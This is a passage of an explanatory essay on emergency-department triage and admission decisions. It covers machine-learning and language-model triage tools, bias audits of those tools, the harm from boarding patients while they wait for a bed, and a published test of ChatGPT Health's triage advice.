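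The harm from over-triage depends on how crowded the department is. In an empty waiting room it does almost no harm, but with 30 patients waiting it could add hours to the man's wait. The relative harm of over-triage and under-triage therefore changes during a shift, while the software described below usually uses fixed cut-offs. In real departments, nurses reduce the effect by reassessing waiting patients, and protocols such as the early ECG bypass the queue.

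### Machine-learning triage tools

Many triage tools are designed to sort patients within level 3, which includes 50% to 70% of emergency patients, according to ACEP Now's *Data Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage*. Staff see patients at levels 1 and 2 quickly and often send those at levels 4 and 5 to a separate fast-track area, while level 3 patients wait a long time and their course is uncertain. A tool that could identify the few level 3 patients who are seriously ill and those who could safely use the fast track would help both groups.

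One such tool, TriageGO, uses a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees that each sort patients using a series of simple questions, such as whether the pulse is above 110. Each tree learns from a different random sample of past visits, and the forest averages their predictions. TriageGO uses facts that a nurse already records at the door, including age, sex, means of arrival, vital signs and main complaint, to estimate the chances that the patient will need intensive care, emergency surgery or admission to hospital.

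The software turns these chances into a recommended level, which the nurse sees on screen and accepts or overrides. For the man with the cough, it might estimate a 40% chance of admission and a 4% chance of intensive care. Whether that makes him level 2 or level 3 depends on cut-offs chosen in advance. These cut-offs set the tool's operating point, which determines how many patients join the queue ahead of others for each critically ill patient found.

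Taylor, Hinson and colleagues (2025) studied the tool in ordinary use at three emergency departments, in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*. According to Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?*, a news account of the study, patients moved through the departments faster once nurses had the tool, and nurses became better at recognising patients who would need admission, surgery or intensive care. The study is more informative than a test on old records because it shows what happened when nurses could ignore the tool's advice.

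The researchers compared visits before and after the departments adopted the tool, so changes in training, staffing or the mix of patients could also explain the results. Nurses who know that a study is under way may also take more care. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) is a later economic evaluation of the tool in the United States, with a model that other hospitals can adapt to estimate its value. Several of the researchers, including Levin and Hinson, work for Danaher, the diagnostics company behind the tool. A trial by independent researchers that introduced the tool to departments in random order, as the PROPER trial did with a rule for pulmonary embolism, would be much stronger evidence.

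Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, compared a software model with more than 500 triage nurses at seven hospitals by having both predict which patients would be admitted. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* reports that the study covered nearly 50,000 visits over two months, and that the model was trained on more than a million earlier ones. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, the nurses were right 81.6% of the time and identified 64.8% of the patients who were admitted, while the model was right 85.4% of the time and identified 70.8%. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve on the model alone.

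Judging from the nurses' figures, about 20% of the patients were admitted, so predicting that everyone would go home would have been right about 80% of the time. The model identified only about 12 more admissions per 1,000 patients than the nurses did. That could help a hospital find beds earlier, but a prediction of admission is a poor guide to who needs a physician in the next ten minutes.

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* reports a much larger effect. It compared a commercial AI system called Infermedica with the Emergency Severity Index and the Manchester system. The odds of death were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester system (odds ratio 0.39, confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47). Better sorting alone is unlikely to save so many lives. In the Kaiser hospitals, under-triage delayed most key steps by a few minutes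 to about half an hour, and it didn't delay heart attack care at all. Differences between the patients or hospitals are more likely to explain most of the gap.

### Language models on real triage records

Language models can read a nurse's free text, whereas random forests need structured data. *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?* (Berthold, 2024) describes an early and widely reported test at the University of California, San Francisco, which drew on 251,000 emergency visits. According to HealthDay's *Large Language Models May Aid Emergency Department Triage* (2024), researchers gave a model the histories of two patients at a time, for 10,000 pairs, and asked which patient was more urgent. The model was right in 89% of pairs.

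Comparing these pairs was easier than real triage. The researchers paired patients with different triage levels and used every combination of levels equally often, so in six pairs out of ten the patients were at least two levels apart. In a real waiting room, the hard choice is usually between two patients at level 3, and the test had no such pairs. The histories also came from notes that physicians write after examining a patient.

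Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, using 39,375 visits to a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, where physicians do the triage and score patients on the Emergency Severity Index. Seven language models received each patient's age, symptoms and any vital signs the physician had recorded. The models had to assign a triage level, choose a clinic and predict whether the patient would be admitted.

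The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Large disagreements lower the score more than small ones. Reported agreement between human experts using structured triage scales ranges from 0.61 to 0.81.

| Model | Agreement with physicians' triage level (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.467 |
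| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.304 |
| Grok 4.0 | 0.261 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 |

On average, every model rated patients as more urgent than the physicians did, but the models differed in their errors on admission. Qwen correctly identified about 79% of the patients who were admitted but only 57% of those who were not. GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than 25% of admitted patients and about 85% of the others. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most balanced, identifying about 75% of each group. A hospital that switched models could therefore replace one kind of error with the opposite kind.

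These results probably understate what language models can do. The researchers used a single prompt with no examples and discarded between 2.1% and 9.6% of the answers because they didn't fit a fixed spreadsheet format. Newer models have since replaced all seven. The physicians could see the patients, while the models had only text. The study did not follow the patients up, so a model that disagreed with a physician may sometimes have been right.

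Training a model on local records improves its agreement with the triage scores in those records. In *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support*, Zhang, Guo and Gong (2026) trained models small enough to run inside a hospital, using 2,083 visits to a Boston hospital. One model matched the recorded triage level for 29% of patients before training and 65% afterwards. The best of the trained models did better than two commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were not trained on the records. The trained models also caught some of the most urgent patients that the commercial models missed.

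However, the descriptions of the patients' illnesses came from hospital discharge notes, which physicians write at the end of a stay. Less than 1% of the patients were at level 4 and none at level 5, so the test included almost nobody with a minor complaint. The researchers also reported a more lenient score, which counts a rating as correct if it is one level too urgent but never if it is not urgent enough. This matches the worst-first principle, but a model could score 91% without sorting at all, by rating every patient in the sample as level 2.

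### What the software learns to copy

A triage model needs past cases that each have a correct answer attached, called a label. Hospitals don't record how urgent each patient truly was, so developers have to use a substitute. If they use the nurses' scores, the model learns the nurses' mistakes along with their skill. A model that copied the Kaiser nurses perfectly would put about a third of critically ill patients at level 3 or below, and checking it against the nurses' scores would show no errors.

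Outcomes such as admission or intensive care are less objective than they seem, because they record the care patients got, which can differ from the care they needed. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients in each of two neighbourhoods need admission, but physicians admit 90 of them from the first and only 60 from the second. A model trained on admissions will estimate an average risk of 9% for the first neighbourhood and 6% for the second. It will look perfectly calibrated because its predictions match the records, but patients from the second neighbourhood will have to look sicker to get the same triage level.

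*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) describes a real algorithm that used the cost of past care as a measure of illness and so underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom the health system had spent less. A similar problem could arise with scans for pulmonary embolism. Abaluck and colleagues found that too few Black patients received them, and a model trained to predict who gets a scan would learn to send fewer Black patients for one.

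Outcomes can also understate urgency when care works well. The Emergency Nurses Association notes that patients with a severe allergic reaction or very low blood sugar may need treatment within minutes and go home a few hours later, so it tells nurses to ignore the likelihood of discharge when they assign level 1. A model trained only to predict admission would rate these patients as low-risk. Including emergency treatments in the label, as Sax and colleagues did, reduces this problem, but the label still misses patients whose emergencies went untreated.

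A third option is to ask experts. In *Development and Comparative Evaluation of Three Artificial Intelligence Models* (Lansiaux, Chazard and colleagues, 2025), senior clinicians in Lille, France, agreed on the correct level for 657 patients after reading the full records. The triage nurses had chosen that level only 30% of the time, partly because they had less information. The method is also expensive, and the small sample affected the results. The best model, which is based on a language model, matched the experts for 90% of patients. But its accuracy was 100% on the patients it had trained on and only 50% on those held back for validation. With 80% of the patients in the training group, those two figures average exactly 90%, which suggests that the reported 90% includes the training patients.

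### Testing for bias

Researchers can also study human decisions by training a model to copy them. Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, call such models "bias mirrors". They trained a language model to reproduce the triage scores that nurses at Bordeaux University Hospital had given. Its agreement with the nurses, a weighted kappa of 0.718, was within the range for human experts. A second language model then rewrote 72,444 patient records, changing men to women and women to men while keeping the medical details the same. Two reviewers, one of them an emergency physician, checked 500 of the rewritten records and found no changes to the clinical facts serious enough to count as a failure.

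The female version of a record was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to get a less urgent score. The gap was 2.2 points on records from the Boston hospital. The gap was largest at level 3, where the nurse's judgement has the most influence, and negligible for the most critical patients. It disappeared when the researchers retrained the model on records with all signs of sex removed.

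The average shift was about a hundredth of a triage level, too small to matter to most individual patients. If real scores followed the same pattern, though, a department that sees 50,000 women a year would rate roughly 550 more of them as less urgent than it would if they were men. Whether that happens at the bedside is uncertain. Changing a patient's sex altered the score in 8.4% of Bordeaux records and 28% of Boston ones, but the shifts went in both directions, and the bias is the small difference left after most of them cancel out. The model also had only what nurses wrote down. If nurses describe the same pain differently in men and women, swapping the sex in the record will not reveal it. Guerra-Adames and colleagues present their results as a source of hypotheses about how nurses behave, not as proof.

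General-purpose language models can be far less stable. Young and Matthews gave five of them 9,346 pairs of invented case descriptions based on the Boston records, in which only the patient's sex and first name differed. The share of pairs that got different triage levels ranged from 9.9% for GPT-4.1-Nano to 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super. Nemotron's changes slightly favoured women. DeepSeek-V3.1 under-triaged the woman 2.15 times as often as the man when it gave the two versions different levels. The ratio for Gemini-3-Flash was 1.34. But DeepSeek's scores predicted hospital admission about equally well for men and women, so a hospital that checked only calibration would have missed the bias.

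Irrelevant details other than sex can also change a score. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) added a single phrase to each of 352 children's records, such as one saying that the family was uninsured or needed an interpreter. They instructed the models to ignore such facts. One small model changed its score 16% of the time before it was trained on nurses' scores and 5% of the time afterward. Larger models and those built for medicine were not reliably more consistent. The trained model's scores could still be wrong, since a model can repeat the same mistake for every version of a patient.

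Some of the added details, such as arrival by ambulance or a recent hospital stay, are harder to dismiss than insurance. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, ran a small test of one older model and found that it treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of severity. In the Boston data, White patients were more likely to come by ambulance than equally urgent Black patients, so a clue that is useful on average can still disadvantage one group.

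Instructions in the prompt do not reliably fix these problems. When Young and Matthews asked the models to reason step by step, all five agreed less with nurses' scores, and four became more likely to assign a different triage level when the patient's sex changed. Hiding the patient's name, age and sex worked better. It cut Gemini's share of changed scores from 11.7% to 0.5%, about how often the model changes its answer when asked the same question twice, and reduced its agreement with nurses by only 2.3%.

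But a triage tool needs to know a patient's age and sex. A physician has to consider a pregnancy outside the womb in a young woman with abdominal pain, and the same fall is more dangerous at 85 than at 25. When Young and Matthews hid the name and sex but not the age, DeepSeek still under-triaged women 1.25 times as often as men.

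## Admit or discharge: decisions when beds are short

Physicians ration hospital beds at the end of the visit, much as triage nurses ration treatment rooms. In Cabrera and colleagues' study of 30-second impressions, physicians chose among five dispositions: home, an observation unit inside the emergency department, an ordinary ward bed, a telemetry bed (where staff monitor the heart rhythm from a distance) and intensive care. Closer monitoring helps staff notice trouble sooner, but it takes more nurses per patient.

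### What physicians weigh

Physicians compare what is likely to happen to a patient at home with what is likely to happen in hospital. Suppose a 79-year-old man has pneumonia, a normal oxygen level and a clear head. He would take the same antibiotic tablets in either place, so the main benefit of admission is that a nurse would notice if he got worse. If his daughter lives with him and his doctor can see him tomorrow, he can get much of that benefit at home. If he lives alone an hour from the hospital, the same pneumonia may justify admitting him. His wishes also count, and he may accept a somewhat higher risk to stay at home.

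Admission can also hurt him. He could catch an infection from another patient, fall on the way to an unfamiliar toilet, become confused, or lose strength that he never regains.

Physicians weigh these things very differently. *Wide Variability in Emergency Physician Admission Rates* covers 41,248 visits to one department, where admission rates ranged from 15.2% to 32.0% among 20 attending physicians. Their patients were similar on average in age and in how often they came by ambulance. Physicians who admitted more patients also had more cases in which Medicaid, the US public insurer for people on low incomes, refused to pay for some of the hospital days. This suggests some of the extra admissions were unnecessary, although an insurer's refusal is a crude measure of medical need.

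### How a shortage sets the threshold

If there are enough beds, the threshold for admission depends on how bad one kind of error is relative to the other, as it did for treatment. A department that considers a missed emergency 19 times as bad as a needless admission should admit anyone whose risk of an emergency is above 5%.

Now suppose 30 patients are candidates for admission and only ten beds are free. If the physicians rank the patients by risk and admit the top ten, the threshold is the tenth patient's risk. If that risk is 20%, the department is acting on a ratio of 80 to 20, or 4:1. The table uses invented risks to show how the ratio changes with the number of beds.

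| Free beds | Risk of the last patient to get a bed | Implied error-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 1.9:1 |
| 10 | 20% | 4:1 |
| 15 | 12% | 7.3:1 |
| 20 | 8% | 11.5:1 |
| 25 | 5% | 19:1 |

This department needs 25 beds to admit every patient it would admit by its own values. With ten, it cannot admit 15 of them. The 4:1 ratio can arise without anyone choosing it, and it can change the next day.

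A physician could fairly object that nobody's values have changed, and that a needless admission now also takes a bed from someone else. The same reasoning can be used to estimate the harm the shortage does. If a needless admission counts as one unit of harm and a missed emergency as 19, admitting the tenth patient prevents 0.2 × 19 = 3.8 units on average and causes 0.8, a net gain of 3. An eleventh bed would be worth nearly as much, so the hospital should open one if it can do so for less than the equivalent of about three needless admissions.

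A model trained on past decisions at a full hospital would learn the 20% cut-off as if it were a medical standard. It would recommend sending home patients with a 15% risk even on days when beds were empty.

### Risk and benefit

Ranking by risk can also give beds to the wrong patients. The benefit of a bed is the difference between how a patient would do with it and without it, and the patients at highest risk are not always the ones a hospital can help most. In this invented example, two beds are available for four patients.

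| Patient | Risk of death at home | Risk of death in hospital | Benefit of the bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-stage heart failure, already on the best treatment | 40% | 38% | 2 points |
| Severe frailty and a chest infection, with good nursing at home | 20% | 19% | 1 point |
| Kidney infection that has spread to the blood | 12% | 3% | 9 points |
| Bleeding stomach ulcer | 8% | 2% | 6 points |

A physician who ranks patients by risk admits the first two and prevents an average of 0.03 deaths, while one who ranks them by benefit admits the other two and prevents an average of 0.15.

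The two rankings agree when a bed cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion. They differ when the sickest patients have conditions that hospital treatment barely changes, or when a hospital stay would harm them. Worst-first lists partly avoid this problem because many of the conditions on them are both dangerous and treatable. The table also leaves out some good reasons a patient can have for wanting a bed, such as pain that the family cannot control at home.

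The benefit of admission is much harder to estimate than risk. Hospital records show how a patient fared after being admitted or after being sent home, but never both. Researchers therefore need to compare similar patients whom physicians treated differently for reasons unrelated to their health. Mullainathan and Obermeyer did this by comparing shifts that tested more with shifts that tested less.

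### What waiting for a bed does to patients

In practice, a physician who wants to admit a patient usually does so even when the wards are full, and the patient boards in the emergency department. The main effect of a bed shortage is therefore delay. In October 2026, more than 170,000 people spent over 12 hours in English emergency departments before they were admitted, transferred or discharged (Church, 2026, *'Immediate' action needed on A&E crisis as 'brutal' winter on the horizon*, Royal College of Emergency Medicine). In the United States, boarding times have climbed steadily in recent years, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ED boarding in 2025*, which cites an analysis of 46 million visits.

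Boarded patients can go without care after the emergency team finishes and before the ward team starts. HospiMedica's *Multicenter Study Quantifies Delays in Care for Emergency Department Boarders* describes research that measured this gap at 56 US hospitals. The gap varied widely between hospitals, and long gaps expose older patients to medication errors and missed assessments. Patients may still be unstable when they are admitted, and Dodge and Patel, who reviewed a 2026 study of boarders whose condition worsened early, advise staff to reassess boarders at set times, especially when shifts change.

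*Association between delays to patient admission from the emergency department* (Jones, Moulton and colleagues, 2022) is the largest English study of the harm from delayed admission. It covers 7.5 million admissions from every major emergency department in England between April 2016 and March 2018. It compares actual deaths within 30 days with those predicted from factors such as each patient's age, sex and other illnesses, the time of day and how crowded the department was. Mortality rose steadily from five hours after arrival until 12 hours, when reliable data ended. It was 8% higher for patients who waited six to eight hours than for those who reached a ward within six hours, and 10% higher for those who waited eight to 12, according to Healio's *Waiting more than 5 hours in ED may increase mortality risk* (2022).

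Jones and colleagues also estimated one extra death for every 82 patients delayed beyond six to eight hours, a larger effect than the percentages imply. Overall, 8.7% of the patients died within 30 days, and an 8% increase on that is about 0.7 percentage points, or one extra death per 143 patients. The figure of 82 must therefore come from a group with a higher starting risk or from a different comparison, and is best treated as a rough estimate.

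A smaller study by Howlett, Cameron and Wood, *Medical patient boarding in the emergency department as a source of crowding*, looked only at the wait for a bed, in three departments in and around Bristol. The average patient with a medical (as opposed to surgical) problem waited 3.5 hours for a decision to admit and another 6.2 hours for a bed. In their own account of the research, they report one extra death for every 69 patients who boarded for more than four hours, as 56% of patients did. For a hospital that admits 12,000 such patients a year, these figures imply about 97 extra deaths.

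Howlett and colleagues' more surprising finding is that each hour of boarding was associated with 2.15 more hours on the ward afterwards. At that rate, the average patient would stay about 13 hours longer, and across 12,000 admissions the extra hours would keep about 18 beds constantly occupied. They conclude that boarding causes the bed shortage more than the shortage causes boarding. They propose that a hospital clear its backlog of about 20 boarded patients by admitting one extra patient a day for three weeks, after which shorter stays should keep beds free.

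The proposal would work only if boarding causes the longer stays. A patient who needs a single room or a specialist ward may wait longer for the right bed and also take longer to recover, even if the wait does no harm. Howlett and colleagues allowed for the number of patients who were fit to leave hospital but had not left. A hospital could test the idea at little cost by trying it, and a group of hospitals could adopt it in random order.

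All of these studies compare patients who waited with patients who didn't, and the two groups differ. Staff rush the sickest patients through, so a simple comparison can make delay look harmless or even helpful. *Intensive care unit admission from the emergency department*, an Australian study, found higher death rates among patients who reached intensive care within four hours than among those who took longer, but the difference disappeared after adjustment.

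The bias can also make waiting look more harmful than it is. *Rapid transfer to specialist orthopaedic ward reduces mortality in hip fracture patients* covers 6,170 people. Those who waited more than four hours for a ward had worse scores on a test of memory and thinking, had more other illnesses and more often arrived out of hours. After adjustment for these scores, illnesses and other factors, their 30-day mortality was still 44% higher. That is a large increase for a few hours' delay, so some of it probably reflects remaining differences between the groups.

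*Corridor care and boarding harm*, a review on the emergency medicine blog St Emlyn's, cites three separate British analyses that found higher mortality among patients who wait. Their agreement makes chance unlikely but does less to rule out a shared bias, since hospital records everywhere contain little information about how ill a patient looked. The most plausible explanation is still that waiting does modest harm, because mortality rises with each further hour of delay and boarded patients do miss care.

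### Whether busy physicians admit differently

When beds are short, physicians should set a higher risk threshold for admitting patients. The little evidence available suggests that pressure sometimes lowers that threshold instead. Howlett and colleagues say that physicians in a crowded department have less time to arrange a safe discharge, so admitting the patient seems easier. They give no figures for this, but if they are right, crowding leads to more admissions, which make the crowding worse.

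Physicians face a similar temptation at the end of a shift. In *The Efficiency of Slacking Off*, Chan (2018) found that emergency physicians accept fewer patients as their shift nears its end. They also spend less time on the patients they accept late, and those patients cost the hospital more. An extra test or an admission can take the place of time at the bedside. In the hour after they would normally finish work, physicians were willing to spend hospital resources worth more than six times their market wage to keep an hour of leisure. That is more than $1,200 for a physician whose time is worth $200 an hour.

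Accepting fewer patients late in a shift helps because physicians then have fewer to treat in a hurry. Chan estimated that physicians cut back by about the amount that is best for the hospital, given that they want to leave on time. How much shifts overlap also matters, since a colleague who has just arrived can take the new patients.

The evidence on testing is mixed. In the Arizona department described earlier, Martini and colleagues found that a physician's later patients got slightly fewer scans. Most earlier studies found more scans when the department was crowded, and the usual explanation was that a scan is quicker than a careful history and examination. Those studies mostly measured how full the whole department was, whereas Martini and colleagues counted each physician's own patients. A full department may also contain sicker people. Martini and colleagues suggest that busy physicians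 sometimes admit a patient instead of waiting for a scan with contrast, but they did not report admissions. If they are right, fewer scans could mean more demand for beds.

Colleagues can add to the pressure. In *Haste or Waste?*, Silver (2020) examines how emergency physicians cut back on care when they work alongside faster peers, and whether doing so makes care worse.

### Three questions for a coronary care bed

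A well-known example of a simple rule for allocating beds comes from a hospital in rural Michigan. According to *The power of simplicity* (Raab and Gigerenzer, 2015), physicians there feared lawsuits and sent about 90% of patients with chest pain to the coronary care unit, which provides intensive care for the heart. Only about 25% needed it. The hospital tried a chart of some 50 probabilities, which the physicians disliked, and two researchers then replaced it with a tree of three questions. Raab and Gigerenzer report that the tree missed fewer patients and raised fewer false alarms than either the chart or the physicians.

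The tree works like this:

1. Does the ECG show a change in the ST segment? If so, the patient goes to coronary care.
2. If not, is chest pain the main complaint? If it isn't, the patient goes to an ordinary bed with heart monitoring.
3. If it is, does the patient have any other warning sign, such as an earlier heart attack or the use of nitroglycerin for chest pain? If so, the patient goes to coronary care, and otherwise to the monitored bed.

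A physician using the tree can stop as soon as an answer decides where the patient goes. The order of the questions also determines how missed cases are weighed against unnecessary admissions. An ECG change alone is enough to send a patient to coronary care, which is the cautious choice for these patients. A designer who wanted fewer admissions could also require chest pain.

The original paper, *What Alters Physicians' Decisions to Admit to the Coronary Care Unit?* (Green and Mehr, 1997), gives a different account. Green and Mehr tested the chart, which used seven facts about the patient to estimate the chance of acute heart disease. For a patient like the 58-year-old woman, with chest pain as the main complaint, a normal ECG and no heart history, the chart gave 19%. Starting in July 1988, they gave junior doctors laminated copies in alternate weeks. The chart made no difference. The doctors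 sent 57% of patients to coronary care in weeks with it and 53% in weeks without it, but both figures were far below the 90% of a few years earlier.

| Period | Patients | Sent to coronary care | Had a heart attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1984 to September 1985 | 108 | 90% | 22% |
| January to June 1988 | 50 | 56% | 24% |
| July 1988 to June 1989 (the trial) | 89 | 54% | 17% |
| July to December 1989 | 45 | 64% | 18% |

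Green had described the chart at a small departmental conference in November 1987, between the first two periods. Green and Mehr think this talk changed the doctors' behaviour by teaching them which facts to look at. Months after the trial, the doctors could not recall the probabilities but could still name the factors. The improvement came with few missed cases, since 13 of the 15 patients with heart attacks in the trial year went straight to coronary care.

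Green and Mehr worked out the three-question tree afterwards, to show how a doctor could do well without calculating anything. On their patients, the tree performed about as well as the full chart, the doctors after the talk, and a rule that counted warning signs. The 1997 results do not show doctors using the tree, but they do support the more modest claim that three well-chosen facts can be as useful as a seven-factor formula. Besides fear of lawsuits, Green and Mehr give another reason for the 90% figure, which is that the hospital encouraged staff to put any patient with chest pain in coronary care.

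The improvement may have other explanations. The junior doctors had changed between 1985 and 1988, and colleagues often questioned unnecessary coronary care admissions at meetings. Hagen (1997), in *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units*, the editorial published with the paper, attributes part of the improvement to this informal feedback. A general change in practice is less likely, because private physicians in the same hospital went on using coronary care at the old rate.

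The choice in Michigan was also less dangerous than the choice between hospital and home, because patients not assigned to coronary care under the tree still had a nurse and a heart monitor. The researchers judged the decisions by whether the patient had a heart attack, but only four of the 89 patients in the trial year had complications that needed coronary care. A heart attack therefore indicated risk, and most of the benefit of coronary care beds probably went to a much smaller group than the patients who had heart attacks.

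*Decision rule improves cardiac triage* reports that once physicians had a later rule for chest pain, the share of patients without major complications whom they sent to an observation unit or an unmonitored ward rose from 21% to 36%. Of the 35 patients who had complications, 33 still went to coronary care or a telemetry bed. Only nine patients had complications in the comparison period, so the study could not have detected a moderate loss of safety.

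### Predicting admission early

Newer software predicts, hours in advance, whether physicians will admit a patient. In *Evaluating an AI Decision Support System for the Emergency Department*, Van Der Haas, Roskamp and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 105,000 past visits to St. Antonius Hospital in the Netherlands, then replayed about 47,000 later visits as if they were happening live. Every ten minutes for up to three hours, the model recalculated the patient's probability of admission from the latest information. Once the probability passed 50%, the model predicted admission, and that prediction was final.

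Physicians took a median of 131 minutes to place an admission order. The model took 20 minutes for the patients it correctly flagged. It performed much better for some groups than for others, and the overall figures below combine the results for all age groups.

| Patients | Flagged patients whom physicians admitted | Admitted patients whom the model flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All | 68% | 79% |
| Aged 18 to 27 | 51% | 46% |
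| Aged 88 or over | 78% | 91% |
| Neurology | 52% | 82% |
| Lung medicine | 75% | 90% |

For the youngest group, the model was right 84% of the time, the same as predicting that everyone would go home. Nearly a third of all flagged patients never got a bed, partly because flags were permanent. One brief rise in the predicted probability above 50% at any of the ten-minute checks counted as a prediction.

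The model's lead over the physicians was probably shorter than 111 minutes, because an admission order records when a physician wrote the decision down, which may be long after the physician expected to admit the patient. The Dutch model identified 79% of the patients who were later admitted and 76% of the others, about the same as the physicians in Cabrera and colleagues' study did at a glance. The hospitals and patients were different, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that a department could get a similar forecast by asking a physician to guess.

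The model's predictions also depend on clinicians' judgement. The most influential inputs were orders for blood tests, such as tests for inflammation and cultures for bacteria, and many of these orders came from clinicians who already suspected a serious illness. Like triage models trained on admissions, the model learns local habits. A model trained on the decisions of the physician who admits 32% of patients would give different advice from one trained on those of the colleague who admits 15%, and neither would estimate how much a patient would benefit from being admitted.

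### Whether an earlier prediction frees a bed

Suppose a physician decides at 3 pm to admit a patient, and the next suitable bed becomes free at 6 pm. If software brings the decision forward by 111 minutes, to 1:09 pm, the patient still gets a bed at 6 pm. The department would record a much faster decision but nearly two more hours of boarding. At the Bristol hospitals, where the average wait for a bed was almost twice the wait for a decision, this would happen to many patients.

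An early request may still move a patient up the queue for beds, ahead of patients the model did not flag. At St. Antonius, this would favour older patients and those with lung disease, because the model is best at identifying them. That could be a good result, since older people may suffer most from long waits, but priority should depend on how much a patient needs the bed rather than on how predictable their admission is.

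False alarms also do more harm when beds are short, because a bed held for someone who later goes home stands empty while another patient waits in a corridor. Van Der Haas and colleagues argue that the model does not endanger patients, because a wrong prediction of admission only makes work for staff, and the people who allocate beds at St. Antonius agreed that the effect would be small. They also argue that patients whose admission the model fails to predict would wait as long as they do now, but this assumes that physicians ignore a low score. The researchers expect the real saving to be smaller than 111 minutes, and they plan a study in a working department.

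Earlier prediction can help when preparation causes the delay. Staff have to clean the room, find a nurse and arrange a porter, and they can start these jobs before the final decision if a bed is about to become free.

Hospitals could also use the predictions to forecast how many beds they will need. Suppose a department has 40 patients: 20 with a 10% chance of admission, ten with a 50% chance and ten with an 80% chance. The expected number of admissions is 2 + 5 + 8 = 15. If the patients' outcomes are independent, the true number will usually fall between about 12 and 18. Staff can make this forecast without knowing which patients will need the beds, and the errors for individual patients partly cancel out. The probabilities must be calibrated, and reducing them to yes-or-no predictions with a 50% cut-off discards most of the information in them.

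If a model predicts admissions a few hours ahead, managers can make more beds available by sending recovered patients home before noon, opening a closed ward or calling in staff. The prediction alone adds no beds, so a trial of such a tool should measure the time from arrival to a ward bed for every patient, including those the model did not flag.

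## How AI triage advice weighs missed emergencies against false alarms

Software that predicts admissions is used after a patient has arrived, but chatbots can affect the earlier decision of whether to go to an emergency department at all. At that point, nobody has examined the person asking, and no nurse is there to override the advice.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a chatbot feature for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers mostly from Mount Sinai began testing it. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it under-triaged 52% of clear emergencies. Researchers have since studied whether it failed to identify the danger or identified it but set too high a threshold for sending people to hospital. Critics also blame the test for the result.

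### The test of ChatGPT Health

The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs or laboratory results. Three physicians assigned each of the 60 vignettes to one of four levels of urgency, and for half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The researchers ran every vignette under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as a lack of insurance, and whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms. The table covers the 480 responses to vignettes with a single correct level.

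| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8% | – |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 21.9% | 1.2% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | – | 51.6% |

In all 33 missed emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It sent none of the home-care patients to an emergency department, and when it made an error with them, it usually advised booking an appointment.

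The 64 emergency responses came from only four vignettes, which covered two conditions. A worsening asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In its explanations for that case, ChatGPT Health identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of failing breathing but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. The other condition was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. ChatGPT Health missed it in five of 16 responses when the vignette included laboratory results and in none when it didn't. Some of its explanations treated normal potassium and kidney results as reassuring, although neither rules out ketoacidosis.

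The researchers also tested ChatGPT Health on four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and aortic dissection. It recognised the emergency in all 128 responses. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that it fails when the danger lies in how an illness will develop. The asthma responses fit that conclusion, but two conditions are too few to show a general pattern.

Reassurance from a friend or relative had a smaller effect than the headline odds ratio of 11.7 suggests. In vignettes where two levels were acceptable, it raised the share of responses that moved to a different level from 3.3% to 13.3%. Of the 32 responses that moved with reassurance, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted. Of all 40 shifts, including the eight without reassurance, only 21 were towards less urgent care. According to the supplement to Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper, clearly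 urgent cases were under-triaged slightly less often with reassurance (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), a difference that could be due to chance. Reassurance seems to have made the advice less stable, but there is little evidence that it made the advice less safe. Race and sex had no significant effect, although the study was too small to rule out an effect that matters.

ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a suicide-prevention banner with a crisis helpline to users at risk, but its errors here are harder to explain as a badly placed threshold. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette gave only symptoms and in none when it added normal blood tests. Across seven scenarios, the banner appeared more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who did. A more cautious threshold would make the banner appear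 more often, but it wouldn't correct the ranking of patients by risk.

### How much the test's format explains

In the published peer review file for Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper, one referee objected that the emergencies covered only two conditions, and that 960 runs were not 960 separate tests if the variations barely changed the answers. The same referee thought the prompts were unlike anything a patient would write. The prompts required the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to choose a single letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first.

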